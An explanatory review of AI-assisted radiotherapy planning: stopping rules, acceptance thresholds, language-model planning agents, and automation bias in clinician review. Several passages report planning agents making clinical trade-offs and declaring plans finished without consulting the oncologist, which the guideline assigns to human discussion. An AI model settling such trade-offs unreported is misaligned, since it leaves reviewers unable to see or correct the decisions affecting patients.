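# Clinician review of AI-proposed radiotherapy plans: stopping rules, acceptance thresholds and automation bias

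## How is a radiotherapy plan made, and who approves it?

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often X-rays that a machine called a linear accelerator aims at the tumour from outside the body. More than half of all people with cancer receive it at some point, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (Chow, 2026). The radiation damages healthy tissue as well as tumour, so a clinical team makes a plan for each patient before the first treatment. The plan contains instructions for the machine and a calculation of the dose that the tumour and the organs around it will receive.

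Software has calculated these doses for decades. It now also does much of the planning, adjusting a draft repeatedly until the dose figures meet the clinic's goals. A physician and a medical physicist then decide whether the team may use the plan. The patient's safety depends on where the software stops and what the reviewers notice, and possibly on how much seeing a plan marked as finished influences their decision to approve it.

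### From scan to prescription

Planning starts with a CT scan of the patient lying in the treatment position. Staff then draw outlines, called contours, around the tumour and nearby organs on the slices of the scan, of which there may be a hundred. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a service in which getting from the scan to an individual plan takes two weeks.

The clinical target volume, or CTV, is the tissue to be treated. In many prostate cancers it is the whole prostate, sometimes with the seminal vesicles or the pelvic lymph nodes. The prostate shifts by a few millimetres as the bladder and rectum fill, and patients don't lie in exactly the same position every day. Planners therefore add a margin around the CTV to form the planning target volume, or PTV. Organs at risk are healthy tissues near the target whose dose the team must limit. For the prostate, these include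 the rectum, which lies directly behind it, and the bladder above.

Radiation dose is measured in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. A radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, prescribes a total dose and divides it into daily sessions called fractions. A common prostate prescription is 60 Gy in 20 fractions, or 3 Gy a day.

Clinics write their rules for a type of case into a planning directive. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prostate directive, which prescribes 60 Gy and sets the PTV margin at 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum is, and 6 mm in every other direction. The rest of the directive is mostly dose-volume metrics, numbers that summarise the dose to a structure. D98 is the dose that at least 98% of the structure receives. V60 is the share of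 the structure that receives 60 Gy or more. Both are read from the dose-volume histogram, a curve that plots how much of a structure receives each dose or more. "D98 of at least 57 Gy" and "V57 of at least 98%" are therefore the same requirement.

The main goals in the directive of Court and colleagues are these:

| Structure | Metric | Mandatory | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate PTV | D98 | at least 57.0 Gy | – |
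| Prostate PTV | D50 (median dose) | 60 Gy, within 1% | – |
| Prostate PTV | D2 (dose to the hottest 2%) | at most 64.2 Gy | at most 63.0 Gy |
| Rectum | V60 | at most 3% | at most 1% |
| Rectum | V40 | at most 50% | at most 38% |
| Bladder | V60 | at most 15% | at most 5% |
| Bladder | V48 | at most 25% | – |

Each figure is an acceptance threshold, the value at which a plan counts as meeting the goal. The mandatory thresholds are hard goals, and a plan should also meet the optimal ones if possible.

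### Reading a pass and a fail

Suppose a finished plan has a D98 of 59.0 Gy for the prostate PTV. That is above the 57.0 Gy minimum, so it passes on that measure. If 0.35% of the rectum receives 60 Gy, the plan also meets both rectal limits. If 2% does, the plan meets the mandatory limit but misses the optimal one, and someone has to judge whether a better plan was possible. In a rectum of 60 cubic centimetres, the gap between the two limits, 1% and 3%, is only a little over one cubic centimetre.

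A fail can hide behind a pass. Court and colleagues deliberately made some plans with a margin of 3 mm all round, smaller than the directive allows. The software built the PTV from the margin that the user had entered, optimised the dose for that PTV, and scored the plan against it. The median D98 for the prostate was 59.0 Gy, a comfortable pass. When the researchers scored the same plans against the PTV that the directive called for, the median fell to 56.2 Gy, which is 0.8 Gy too low. The dose had not changed at all, only the outline in which they measured it. (Whether reviewers notice such an error is a separate matter, and a large one.)

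Whether a plan passes depends partly on the clinic's goals. *A rule‐based, feedback‐driven framework for fully automated prostate VMAT planning* (Sangster, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a clinic in Christchurch, New Zealand, that also gives 60 Gy and has the same rectal limits at that dose, but looser bladder limits. In one of its automated plans, 27.3% of the bladder received 48 Gy or more. That missed the clinic's optimal goal of 25% but was well within its mandatory limit of 50%. The plan would have failed under the directive in the table, where 25% is the mandatory limit. Christchurch also requires only 95% of the PTV to receive 57 Gy, whereas the directive requires 98%. A reviewer who is told that a plan met all its goals therefore learns little without knowing which goals the software used.

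### The two loops

Modern machines can vary the shape and intensity of the beam as they rotate around the patient, a technique called volumetric modulated arc therapy, or VMAT. This involves too many variables for a person to set by hand, so the planner specifies the dose wanted in each structure, and a treatment planning system searches for beam settings that come close to delivering it.

Liu, Pastor-Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision*, set the problem out as one loop inside another. The inner loop is an optimisation:

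minimise over x ≥ 0:  Σₚ wₚ ([Ax]ₚ − dₚ)² + Σₛ wₛ (max{0, [Ax]ₛ − dₛ})²

Here x is the list of beam intensities, and the matrix A converts them into the dose in each small cube of tissue, or voxel, so Ax is the dose throughout the patient. Each target p has an objective dose dₚ and a weight wₚ, and each organ at risk s has an objective dose dₛ and a weight wₛ. Liu and colleagues add the constraint that the D95 of each target must equal the prescribed dose.

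The target term penalizes both underdose and overdose, while the rectum term penalizes only overdose. If both objectives are 60 Gy, a target voxel adds four times the target's weight to the sum at either 58 or 62 Gy. A rectal voxel adds four times the rectum's weight at 62 Gy and nothing at 58 Gy. Where the PTV touches or overlaps the rectum, no beam arrangement brings both terms to zero. The ratio of the weights then determines which tissue's objective is missed by more.

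That sum has no term for "at most 3% of the rectum", so a plan can have the lowest possible total for its weights and still fail the directive because the weights were wrong for that patient's anatomy. In an outer loop, a person or a program therefore compares the result of each optimisation with the clinical goals, changes the weights or the objective doses, and runs the inner loop again. The whole cycle is the planning loop, and the condition that ends it is the stopping rule.

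For most of the technique's history, a person ran the outer loop by trial and error. Sangster and colleagues write that experienced planners in Christchurch began from a standard template and adjusted it over several cycles. They had no written rule for when to stop. They relied on experience, their impression of the plan's quality, and "workflow considerations", provided that the plan met every mandatory limit and the physician found it acceptable. Different planners stopped at different points.

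The clinic's script replaces those habits with fixed steps. It begins with loose objectives, tightens them, and then checks whether the target still receives enough dose. If not, the script finds the organ objective with the highest weight, relaxes it a little, and optimises again. Sangster and colleagues tested the script on 50 past patients, and it took an average of 38.7 minutes per patient. They informally estimated that manual planning takes about two hours.

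To save time, the system optimises the plan on a coarse grid of points, about 5 mm apart in the Christchurch template, and finally recalculates the dose at 2 mm. The recalculation can change whether a plan meets a dose limit. In two of the 50 cases, the share of the rectum receiving 60 Gy was within the 1% limit on the coarse grid but over it on the fine one, so the script had to optimise again.

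### Who signs

*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) is a minimum standard for checking plans, published by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. It makes the radiation oncologist solely responsible for the prescription and for outlining the target. The oncologist may delegate outlining the PTV and the organs at risk to a planner, with written instructions, but must approve every contour before approving the plan. The planner is usually a dosimetrist (a specialist in dose planning) or a physicist.

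Sometimes the goals conflict and no plan meets them all. Under the guideline, the planner should then talk to the oncologist, agree on a reasonable compromise and record it. An automated script that relaxes an organ's objective to restore target coverage also makes a trade-off, though a milder one, because it changes the optimiser's settings but not the clinical limits. Nobody discusses this trade-off with the oncologist, who sees only the outcome.

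The plan then goes through two reviews. In physician review, the oncologist judges whether the plan is good treatment for this patient, checking that the contours are right, the high dose follows the shape of the target, and the doses to the organs are tolerable. Xia and colleagues hold the oncologist ultimately responsible for the quality of any plan the clinic accepts. In physics review, a medical physicist mainly checks the plan's integrity. Before the first fraction, the physicist confirms, among many other things, that the plan matches the prescription and uses the right scan, that the dose grid covers the important organs, and that a second, independent dose calculation agrees to within 5%. The duties overlap somewhat, since the physicist also checks whether the dose metrics look reasonable. Court and colleagues take it as standard that the physician goes first, so the physicist reviews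 a plan that a doctor has already approved.

Radiation therapists, who operate the machine, recheck the plan and the patient's details before delivering the treatment. A physicist reviews the records at least once every five fractions. If anyone revokes an approval, treatment must stop. These repeated checks are meant to catch errors. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis in which a third of the errors reported to a radiotherapy incident-learning system arose during planning and pre-treatment checks.

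### What software now does

Clinics adopted AI for contouring before they adopted it for treatment planning. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 radiotherapy professionals, of whom 68 used AI at work. Of those 68, 88.2% used it for contouring and 23.5% for treatment planning. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a conference, so the true rates are probably lower. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, similarly report from the literature that widespread clinical use of automated planning remains limited and relies on simple methods, while more advanced systems are mostly confined to the large academic centres that built them.

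Some clinics have nevertheless used automated planning for years. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first 500 consecutive plans from a script for head and neck cancer, in use at Stanford since April 2020. The physician approves the contours, and the planner starts the script, which places the beams and sets the first objectives in under five minutes. The script then pauses while the planner inspects the set-up and corrects it if necessary. The planner then launches the optimisation loop, which runs for 50 to 60 minutes without help. Users said they valued the pause, particularly for patients with unusual anatomy.

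The Catharina hospital in the Netherlands uses AI to draft whole plans, and a radiation oncologist still checks every proposal. Planning for breast cancer there takes about 85 minutes and could fall to 20 or 25, a hospital researcher says in Skipr's *AI maakt behandelplannen radiotherapie in Catharina Ziekenhuis* (2026). In September 2026 the company Radformation announced US clearance for a VMAT planning module that lets planners compare several options before choosing one, Imaging Technology News reported in *Automated VMAT Planning Receives FDA Clearance* (2026).

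These systems follow programmed rules or use models trained on past plans. Liu and colleagues instead used GPT-4V, a general-purpose AI model, to run the outer loop. It reads images of the dose and tables of the dose-volume histogram, then proposes new weights. A system in which a language model runs some or all of the planning loop is called a planning agent. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on research software with data from 30 past patients.

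Researchers disagree about how much of the loop people should give up. Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026), in *Parallel/Opposed*, set out both positions. Carlos Cardenas wants systems that need as little routine intervention as possible. People would still set the intent and the limits and approve the plan, but they would no longer tune weights case by case, because that makes quality depend on the planner. Joseph Harms agrees that manual planning varies too much and that nobody wants unsupervised planning, but argues that planners learn how a system fails by working with it, and that they look harder at a plan they are trying to improve than at one they only have to check. If Harms is right, automating the outer loop also weakens the review that is supposed to catch its mistakes.

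Several groups have tried to classify how such work is divided between software and clinicians. At a 2023 workshop, ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, compared automated planning to an aircraft's autopilot and asked whether the human "pilot" should sit at the very end of the chain or somewhere in the middle. *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?* (Callens, Malone and colleagues, 2024), which came out of that workshop, proposes a taxonomy of automation levels modelled on aviation, with the human role at each. For medical AI agents in general, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) distinguishes assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous operation. The clinical systems above seem to belong in the cooperative class, where the software carries out a whole task and a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. *Levels of Autonomy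 for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A planner who tunes weights by hand is close to an operator, and a physician who sees only the finished plan is close to an approver. The paper treats the level as a design choice, separate from what the system is capable of.

### Automation bias and complacency

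An approver can make errors that an operator cannot. Elizabeth Covington, who directs quality and safety in radiation oncology at the University of Michigan, distinguishes two of these in McEntee's *Automation in the radiotherapy workflow* (2023). Automation complacency is failing to supervise an automated system vigilantly enough. Automation bias is the tendency to favour the system's output over contradictory information, even when that information is correct.

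Human-factors researchers usually divide automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. This could easily happen with the plans that have the 3 mm margin. The software reports every target goal as met and gives no warning, so a reviewer who relies on warnings never measures the margin. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine when it is wrong. Suppose the software outlines the rectum too short, so that the rectal dose looks acceptable. A physician who sees that the outline stops early, but approves the plan because the report shows a pass, has made this error.

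Complacency and omission are hard for an observer to tell apart because both end in an error that nobody caught. A missed error does not prove that either occurred, since reviewers also miss mistakes in plans made by hand. To show that automation caused the misses, an experiment has to compare reviewers' performance with and without the machine's output.

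## How does an automated planning loop decide that a plan is finished?

An automated planning loop could run indefinitely, because almost any change to an optimization weight gives a slightly different plan, with less dose in one organ and more in another. Developers must therefore choose a stopping rule, and most also set a maximum number of rounds in case the software never satisfies the rule. The physician usually sees only the final plan, so these two choices strongly influence which plan gets reviewed.

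### Limits, predictions and calculated doses

A stopping rule compares two doses, and systems differ in which two they compare. For the parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear, a common clinical limit is a mean dose of 26 Gy for all patients. A dose prediction is an estimate for one patient. A model trained on past plans might predict 18 Gy for someone whose gland lies well away from the tumour. The treatment planning system then calculates the dose from the actual beam settings and might get 23 Gy.

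That plan is 3 Gy below the clinical limit but 5 Gy above the predicted dose, so a loop that checks only the limit would stop, while one that checks only the prediction would continue. In a patient whose parotid overlaps the target, the predicted dose might be 33 Gy and the calculated dose 32 Gy. The loop that checks the prediction would then stop even though the plan is 6 Gy over the limit.

Full optimisation is slow, so some systems also use a quick estimate. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research environment for head and neck cancer in which a language model proposes 12 weights at a time, which the optimiser uses to steer the plan towards a predicted dose. A separate statistical model immediately estimates how much the weights would reduce the plan's violations of ten clinical limits. The language model can request a full optimisation and dose calculation only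 three times, and it can end the loop at any point within 16 turns.

The quick estimate was too inaccurate for deciding when to stop. For the weights the agent sent for full calculation, it was off by 0.36 Gy on average, while the agent's total improvement over the starting plan averaged 0.61 Gy. In 18% of cases it was wrong about whether the weights helped at all. The environment chooses its final plan from those with a fully calculated dose, taking the one with the smallest average violation.

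The best-performing agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended the loop itself in 599 of 600 planning problems (60 patients, each with ten different dose predictions). Of the resulting plans, 20.5% met every clinical limit, compared with 15.0% of the expert reference plans for the same patients. With limits this hard to meet, a loop that stopped only when a plan met all of them would usually run out of rounds.

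### Every goal passes

In many cases the limits are easier to meet, and the simplest rule is to continue until the plan meets all of them. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a planning agent at Henry Ford Health in Detroit that follows this rule. SAGE plans stereotactic radiosurgery, which delivers the whole dose to a small brain tumour in a single session.

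In each round, a language model reads the current dose values and proposes new priorities for the objectives. Eclipse, Varian's commercial treatment planning system, then optimises the plan and calculates the dose. Ordinary code, not the language model, compares the result with the clinic's goals. For instance, the prescribed dose must cover at least 95% of the PTV, and no more than 10 cubic centimetres of normal brain may receive 12 Gy or more. If the plan meets every goal, the loop ends. If no plan does so within ten rounds, the software keeps the best one it has found.

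A rule like this ends the search at the first plan that passes, however easily it passes. In *OpenGray*, Nusrat and Thind (2026) examined 39 later SAGE runs, 28 of which ended after a single dose calculation. Those plans may have had little room for improvement, but the loop stopped without checking.

*Single click automated breast planning with iterative optimization* (Archibald-Heeren, Byrne and colleagues, 2020) describes the risk of "under-planning", in which an organ receives more dose than it needs to because the plan met its goals too soon. The software aims to pass every goal. It runs 100 iterations of the optimiser, calculates the full dose, and multiplies the weight of any failed goal by 1.2 to 3. But if the plan met an organ's objective easily, the software lowers that objective to 90% of the dose just achieved and runs again. For example, a heart that received 2 Gy would get a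 new objective of 1.8 Gy. The software stops after at most 600 optimiser iterations, or six rounds.

The researchers replanned 100 past breast cancer patients in this way. Automated and manual plans differed significantly on 16 of 39 dose metrics, and the automated plans were better on 14 of those. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tightening, because the researchers did not run the software without it.

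When a loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, the software also needs a rule for which plan to keep. Abrar, Jia and Chi (2026), in *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, tested an agent that earns one point for each goal met and stops when it has met every goal or after 20 rounds. When they gave it typical settings from earlier successful plans, it met every goal in two to five rounds on average. Without those settings, it used all 20 rounds on every liver case, and the average score fell from 2.5 to 2.2 out of 4. A loop that kept the best plan, counting the starting one, could not have ended with a lower average score than it started with. The software would still need a definition of "best", because it is hard to rank a plan with one large miss against a plan with two small ones.

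### Close enough to a reference

Instead of checking fixed limits, a loop can aim for a plan that the clinic already considers good. Wang and Xing (2016), in *Application programming in C# environment with recorded user software interactions*, built an "autopilot" that operates Eclipse by replaying recorded mouse clicks and keystrokes. For each new patient it takes a reference plan from a library of past cases with the same prescription and similar anatomy. The loop ends when

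|d − d_ref| < ε

for every structure and every segment of its dose-volume histogram. Here d is the new plan's calculated dose, d_ref is the reference plan's dose at the same point, and ε is the tolerance, which Wang and Xing set at 3% of the reference value. If the reference plan gives part of the bladder 40 Gy, anything between 38.8 and 41.2 Gy will do. The loop also ends after 50 rounds.

This comparison does not use the clinical limit. If the spinal cord receives 44.5 Gy in the reference plan, the band extends to 45.8 Gy, which is over the common limit of 45 Gy. The formula also counts a dose 4% below the reference as a miss, just like one 4% above, although a lower dose to an organ is desirable. Wang and Xing therefore added a step after the loop ends, in which the software tries to improve each segment of the histogram in turn and accepts a change only if no other segment gets worse.

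The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. The autopilot rejects a candidate if its contours differ from the patient's by more than 1–3 mm for a small structure such as the optic nerve, or 5–15 mm for a large one. But in the one prostate case Wang and Xing tried, the rectum lay closer to the target than in the reference patient, so its dose ended up further from the reference. They tested only four cases, so it is unknown how often the library would lack a good match.

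A planning loop can also stop once each target's dose is within a set tolerance of its prescription. Dekker and Everaars (2026) automated plans that treat several brain tumours together in *Automatic single-isocenter multiple-target cranial stereotactic treatment plan optimization via planning system scripting*. Their clinic in Kingston, Ontario, requires the D95 of every PTV to be within 1% of its prescribed dose, and the tool used a tolerance of 0.5% in their study. After each optimisation, the tool scales the plan so that one chosen target receives exactly its prescribed dose, then measures the error in the others. If another target is 2% too low, the tool raises that target's objective by 2% and re-optimises, for at most ten rounds.

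The 0.5% threshold measures distance from the prescription, not whether the plan is still changing, although Dekker and Everaars call it a "convergence threshold". The tool runs a full dose calculation in every round because the optimiser's own dose curves come from a simpler algorithm on a different grid. The same kind of discrepancy between the optimiser's dose and the full calculation made the Christchurch script optimise two of its prostate plans again. In the ten cases Dekker and Everaars timed, the tool took about four rounds and six minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes by hand.

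The rule checks only the targets. In five of the 20 test cases, the researchers added objectives to protect the brainstem or the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross. The optimiser used these objectives, but the loop would have ended whether or not the organ doses were acceptable. A medical physicist, who knew that software had made the plans, checked the organ doses and found that all the plans met the clinic's limits. No single oncologist reviewed the whole set.

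### A prediction becomes the target

A prediction model can produce a target for any patient, even when a library contains no close match. Ning, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning-driven automated treatment planning framework for cervical cancer patients*, used 458 past plans from a hospital in Harbin, China, most of them to train a neural network that predicts the dose throughout the body. For a new patient, a script takes dose-volume metrics from the prediction and uses them as targets. Monaco, another commercial planning system, optimises a plan, and the script compares the plan's metrics with the targets. The script changes only the objectives for metrics that fall short, each by 2%, and runs the optimisation again. After at most five rounds, it keeps the plan closest to the targets.

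So the loop checks whether the plan is about as good as the hospital's past plans would suggest. This standard is stricter than a fixed limit for an easy patient and looser for a hard one. The target is uncertain, because the predicted dose-volume figures for the test patients differed from those of the real plans by about 1.2 Gy on average. A 2% step on an objective of 45 Gy is 0.9 Gy, so the loop can use a round to close a gap smaller than the prediction's average error.

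The automated plans were good on most measures. They covered the target as well as the manual plans did, and the share of the rectum receiving 40 Gy fell from 20.7% to 13.4%. However, the share of the left femoral head (the top of the thigh bone) receiving 30 Gy rose from 18.9% to 24.4%, and the right one rose similarly. Many oncologists would probably accept this trade-off, but a reviewer who saw only the finished plan would not know that the software had made it, or whether the loop had stopped because it reached its targets or because it had used all five rounds.

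### No further progress

Nobody can be sure, before trying to plan a case, how low an organ's dose can go. In *Replacing manual planning with automatic iterative planning for locally advanced rectal cancer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore set the ideal dose for every organ to zero. No plan can achieve that, so their system stops when asking for less dose no longer has much effect, rather than when an organ has met its goal.

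The system begins with a step of 2 Gy for each organ's mean dose. After each round, it divides the reduction it achieved by the reduction it asked for, which gives a ratio g, and sets the next request:

next step = tanh(2g) × last step

The planning loop ends when its steps fall below a minimum, 0.1 Gy for doses and 20 for weights, or after 15 rounds. Each step is the previous one multiplied by tanh(2g), where g is the fraction of the last requested change that was achieved. Because tanh is always below 1, the steps can only shrink. For example, if a requested reduction of 2 Gy lowers the organ's dose by 1 Gy, g is 0.5 and the next request is for a further 1.5 Gy. If the dose falls by only 0.1 Gy, the next request is for 0.2 Gy. In 106 past patients, the loop averaged 6.8 rounds and 37 minutes.

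With no thresholds for the organs, the weights largely determine which organ is spared at another's expense. The starting template gave the same weight to the bladder, the femoral heads, the bone marrow and a region around the small bowel. An experienced physicist then compared 30 automatic plans with the manual ones, without knowing which was which, and judged the automatic plan at least as good in 23 cases. In the other seven, the manual plan gave the bladder a lower dose, and the physicist thought the bladder mattered more.

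### A language model judges the plan

Some planning agents rely on a language model's judgment instead of a formula to decide when to stop. In GPT-RadPlan, which Liu and colleagues built on GPT-4V, the same model acts as planner and as evaluator, judging whether the plan satisfies the physician's written requirements. The loop ends when the evaluator approves the plan or the limit on rounds is reached. It typically took three to six rounds over two to three hours.

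GPT-RadPlan could meet the whole protocol in the 17 prostate cases, but in the 13 head and neck cases its plans could not satisfy every requirement at once, which is also common in manual planning. The loop therefore ended with at least one requirement unmet. Which requirements were missed depended partly on the prompt, because the model prioritizes goals in the order the prompt lists them.

*Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one run in enough detail to follow such a loop from start to finish. The agent used GPT-4.1 to adjust objectives in Eclipse for head and neck cancer, without past plans to copy. For this patient, the physician set maximum doses of 70 Gy for the mandible (the lower jaw), 25 Gy for the brainstem, and 45 Gy for the spinal cord with a 5 mm margin. The researchers treated these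 as hard goals. The physician also asked for a median dose of 25 to 30 Gy to the larynx, and wrote only "minimize" for the pharynx.

The loop began with a plan optimised for the targets alone. The agent then set its first organ objectives close to the physician's figures, using a value at the edge of any range. For the pharynx, it set a median dose of 45 Gy. The pharynx dose fell easily, so the agent lowered the objective.

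The mandible was harder to spare. The agent lowered its objective to 58 Gy, 12 Gy below the clinical limit. Planners do this routinely because the penalty grows with the square of the excess dose. A voxel at 70 Gy adds 4 times the mandible's weight to the total penalty if the objective is 68 Gy, but 144 times if it is 58 Gy, so the lower objective creates a much stronger incentive to reduce the dose. Even so, the maximum dose levelled off at around 70 Gy while the penalty rose sharply. The agent wrote that further sparing "is difficult and may compromise PTV coverage", and it relaxed the objective. It did much the same for the brainstem and spinal cord. The whole run took less than five minutes.

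An experienced planner might have done the same. Still, before any clinician saw the plan, the agent had decided what "minimize" meant for the pharynx, how strongly to limit the dose to each organ, and that target coverage mattered more than any further reduction in the mandible dose. It had also decided that the plan was ready, and Yang and colleagues give no numerical condition for that decision. A physician would see a mandible dose of about 70 Gy in the finished plan, but would need the log to learn that the software had set a 58 Gy objective and then relaxed it. The guideline by Xia and colleagues calls for a human planner to talk to the oncologist when no plan can resolve a conflict.

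Across the study's 20 patients, the maximum mandible dose averaged 70.9 Gy in the agent's plans and 72.1 Gy in the clinical plans, which physicians had approved. At least some of the approved plans therefore also exceeded the 70 Gy goal. Physicians evidently relax this goal in practice, which makes it harder to write a stopping rule that matches what they would accept.

### What SAGE's reviewer accepted and sent back

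Nusrat and colleagues included a human reviewer in the design of their SAGE study. They replanned treatment for 41 patients whom the hospital had treated between 2022 and 2024. Each patient had one brain metastasis (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body) and a prescription of 18 Gy in one session. They ran SAGE with two language models, Llama 3.1-70B and QwQ-32B, the second of which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Both used the beam directions from the patient's clinical plan rather than choosing their own.

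| | Clinical plans | SAGE with QwQ-32B | SAGE with Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median PTV coverage | 96.5% | 96.8% | 96.2% |

No SAGE plan fell below the 95% minimum. The QwQ-32B plans did not differ significantly from the clinical plans in coverage, maximum dose, conformity (how closely the high-dose region fits the target) or how steeply the dose fell outside the target. Modest differences remain possible, because there were 41 patients and no formal test of equivalence. Most SAGE plans, but not all, met the limit on normal brain dose, so some presumably went to review after ten rounds without meeting it.

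The reasoning model's plans differed significantly from the human plans in the dose to only one organ, the right cochlea (part of the inner ear), which received less. Nusrat and colleagues suggest that human planners stop once an organ meets its limit, while the model kept reducing the dose. However, SAGE's code also stops as soon as every goal is met, so the model could not have continued past that point. The dose to the left cochlea was not significantly lower, and the researchers could not explain why.

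One medical physicist reviewed all the plans. The physicist accepted a plan if it met all the numerical criteria and returned it if its conformity missed a benchmark. Nusrat and colleagues do not report how many plans were accepted and how many were returned. The physicist gave the same written request for every returned plan, which was to improve conformity while keeping target coverage and respecting the organ limits, and could not adapt it to the patient.

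Conformity improved significantly with both models after the request. The median came close to that of the clinical plans with QwQ-32B but remained further away with Llama 3.1-70B. This is good evidence that a short instruction can improve a plan that the loop had treated as finished. Because the reviewer applied fixed numbers and no oncologist assessed the plans, the result is weak evidence about clinical judgement. It also suggests that the original stopping rule was missing a criterion, since the code could have flagged the same plans if the developers had included the conformity benchmark among the goals.

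### The rules side by side

The last column of this table gives the plan that each loop hands over, whether or not the study included a clinical review.

| System | Stops when | What it compares | Limit | What reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, Nusrat and colleagues | Every goal passes | Calculated dose with clinical limits | 10 rounds | The first plan to pass, or the best of ten |
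| Breast system, Archibald-Heeren and colleagues | Every goal passes, after tightening easy objectives | Calculated dose with clinical limits | 600 optimiser iterations | A plan that passed, or one with goals still unmet |
| Eclipse autopilot, Wang and Xing | All doses are within 3% of the reference | Calculated dose with a past patient's plan | 50 rounds | A plan resembling the reference, after a final attempt to improve it |
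| Cranial system, Dekker and Everaars | Every target's D95 is within 0.5% of its prescription | Calculated target dose with the prescription | 10 rounds | A plan whose organ doses the rule has not checked |
| Cervical system, Ning and colleagues | The plan meets its predicted metrics | Optimised plan's dose with predicted dose | 5 rounds | A plan that met the prediction, or the closest attempt |
| Rectal system, Liu, Wang and colleagues | Adjustments become very small | Latest dose reduction with the reduction requested | 15 rounds | A plan with little left to gain under the chosen weights |
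| GPT-RadPlan, Liu and colleagues | The language model approves the plan | Calculated dose with written requirements | A set maximum | A plan the model approved, or the result when rounds ran out |
| Head and neck agent, Yang and colleagues | No numerical rule given | Calculated dose with the physician's goals and earlier rounds | None given | A plan reflecting the agent's own trade-offs |

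## How good is a plan that stopped inside its tolerance band?

Any of these loops can produce a plan that passes but is still poor. The organ limits may be far above the doses the patient's anatomy allows. If the loop stopped on a predicted dose, the prediction may have been too low. Some faults don't show up in any of the listed goals. Many loops also have a tolerance band, which is how far a plan's value can miss its target before the software stops treating the goal as met. A band above an organ limit lets the loop stop a little sooner.

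### A limit is not the best achievable dose

A clinic sets the same organ limit for every patient with a given type of cancer, so the limit has to be loose enough for patients whose organ touches the target. Under the prostate directive of Court and colleagues, a loop could stop with 3% of the rectum receiving 60 Gy when a few more rounds would have reduced that to 1%. Both plans would pass, so to find out whether a lower dose was possible, someone has to replan the case or estimate the best achievable dose from the patient's anatomy.

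Knowledge-based planning makes such estimates with a model trained on past plans to predict how the dose in an organ falls with distance from the target. Moore, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Unnecessary Normal Tissue Complication Risks due to Suboptimal Planning*, applied the method to 219 plans from the multicentre trial RTOG 0126, all for patients who received 79.2 Gy to the prostate. They trained a model on the 22 plans with the least avoidable rectal risk and used it to predict the rectal dose each of the 219 patients could have received.

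To turn doses into risks, they used a standard formula for the probability of a complication:

P = Φ((D_eff − TD50) / (m × TD50))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and D_eff expresses the uneven dose in the rectum as one equivalent dose. TD50, here 76.9 Gy, is the equivalent dose at which half of patients would have a rectal complication of at least moderate severity. The constant m, here 0.13, sets how steeply the risk rises with dose. Increasing the equivalent dose from 60 Gy to 65 Gy raises the risk from just under 5% to about 12%.

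The excess risk (the actual plan's risk minus the predicted plan's) averaged 4.7 percentage points. It was at least 5 points in 42.9% of patients and at least 10 points in 9.1%. For comparison, 15.1% of the trial's patients given the same dose and technique developed a bowel complication of this severity within three years. Moore and colleagues then replanned 30 cases and achieved the predicted sparing of the rectum in all but one. Just as much of the target received the full dose, but the dose within the target became less even.

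The replanning is strong evidence that planners could have reduced the rectal dose further, but the evidence that the excess dose harmed patients is weaker. Among patients with favourable anatomy, 10 of the 73 with high excess risk had complications, compared with 6 of the 73 with low excess risk, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Patients with difficult anatomy had less excess risk than the others. That is what one would expect if planners worked until they met the limit and then stopped, since easy cases would meet it with little effort. (Errors in the prediction could produce some of the same pattern, because an overestimate of the achievable risk makes the excess look small.)

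Tol, Dahele and colleagues (2015), in *Can knowledge-based DVH predictions be used for automated, individualized quality assurance*, tested whether a commercial version of the method could pick out such plans. Among 20 manual plans for head and neck cancer, they flagged any with a mean dose more than 3 Gy above the prediction in the salivary glands, 5 Gy in the mouth or 7 Gy in the swallowing muscles. They flagged half of the plans, and replanning confirmed that these could be improved. They also flagged four of 20 automated plans for the same patients, all because of the dose to the mouth. The thresholds were arbitrary, and the predicted doses were too low for organs that overlapped heavily with the target, so a flag on one of those organs could be a false alarm.

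A more direct test is to give the same software both kinds of goal. Visak, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing population‐based to personalized planning strategies for head and neck adaptive radiotherapy*, did this for 20 patients with a pre-release version of Ethos, a Varian planning system. Plans made from standard limits gave the parotid on the side away from the tumour a mean dose of 20.0 Gy, below the common limit of 26 Gy. Plans made with goals from a knowledge-based model, refined by a planner, gave it a mean of 15.0 Gy. The researchers scaled both sets of plans to the same target coverage. A reviewer checking only against the 26 Gy limit would have had no reason to question the first set.

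The gap is smaller in some settings. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Radiotherapy Plan Quality Assurance in NRG Oncology Trials*, examined 139 X-ray plans from a trial in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The plans met the trial's limits on average, but knowledge-based replans lowered the average dose by 0.9 Gy in the spinal cord and by 3.6 Gy in the region around the optic chiasm, with similar target coverage. The change at the chiasm had a standard deviation of 6.8 Gy, so some replans probably gave a higher dose there than the original plans.

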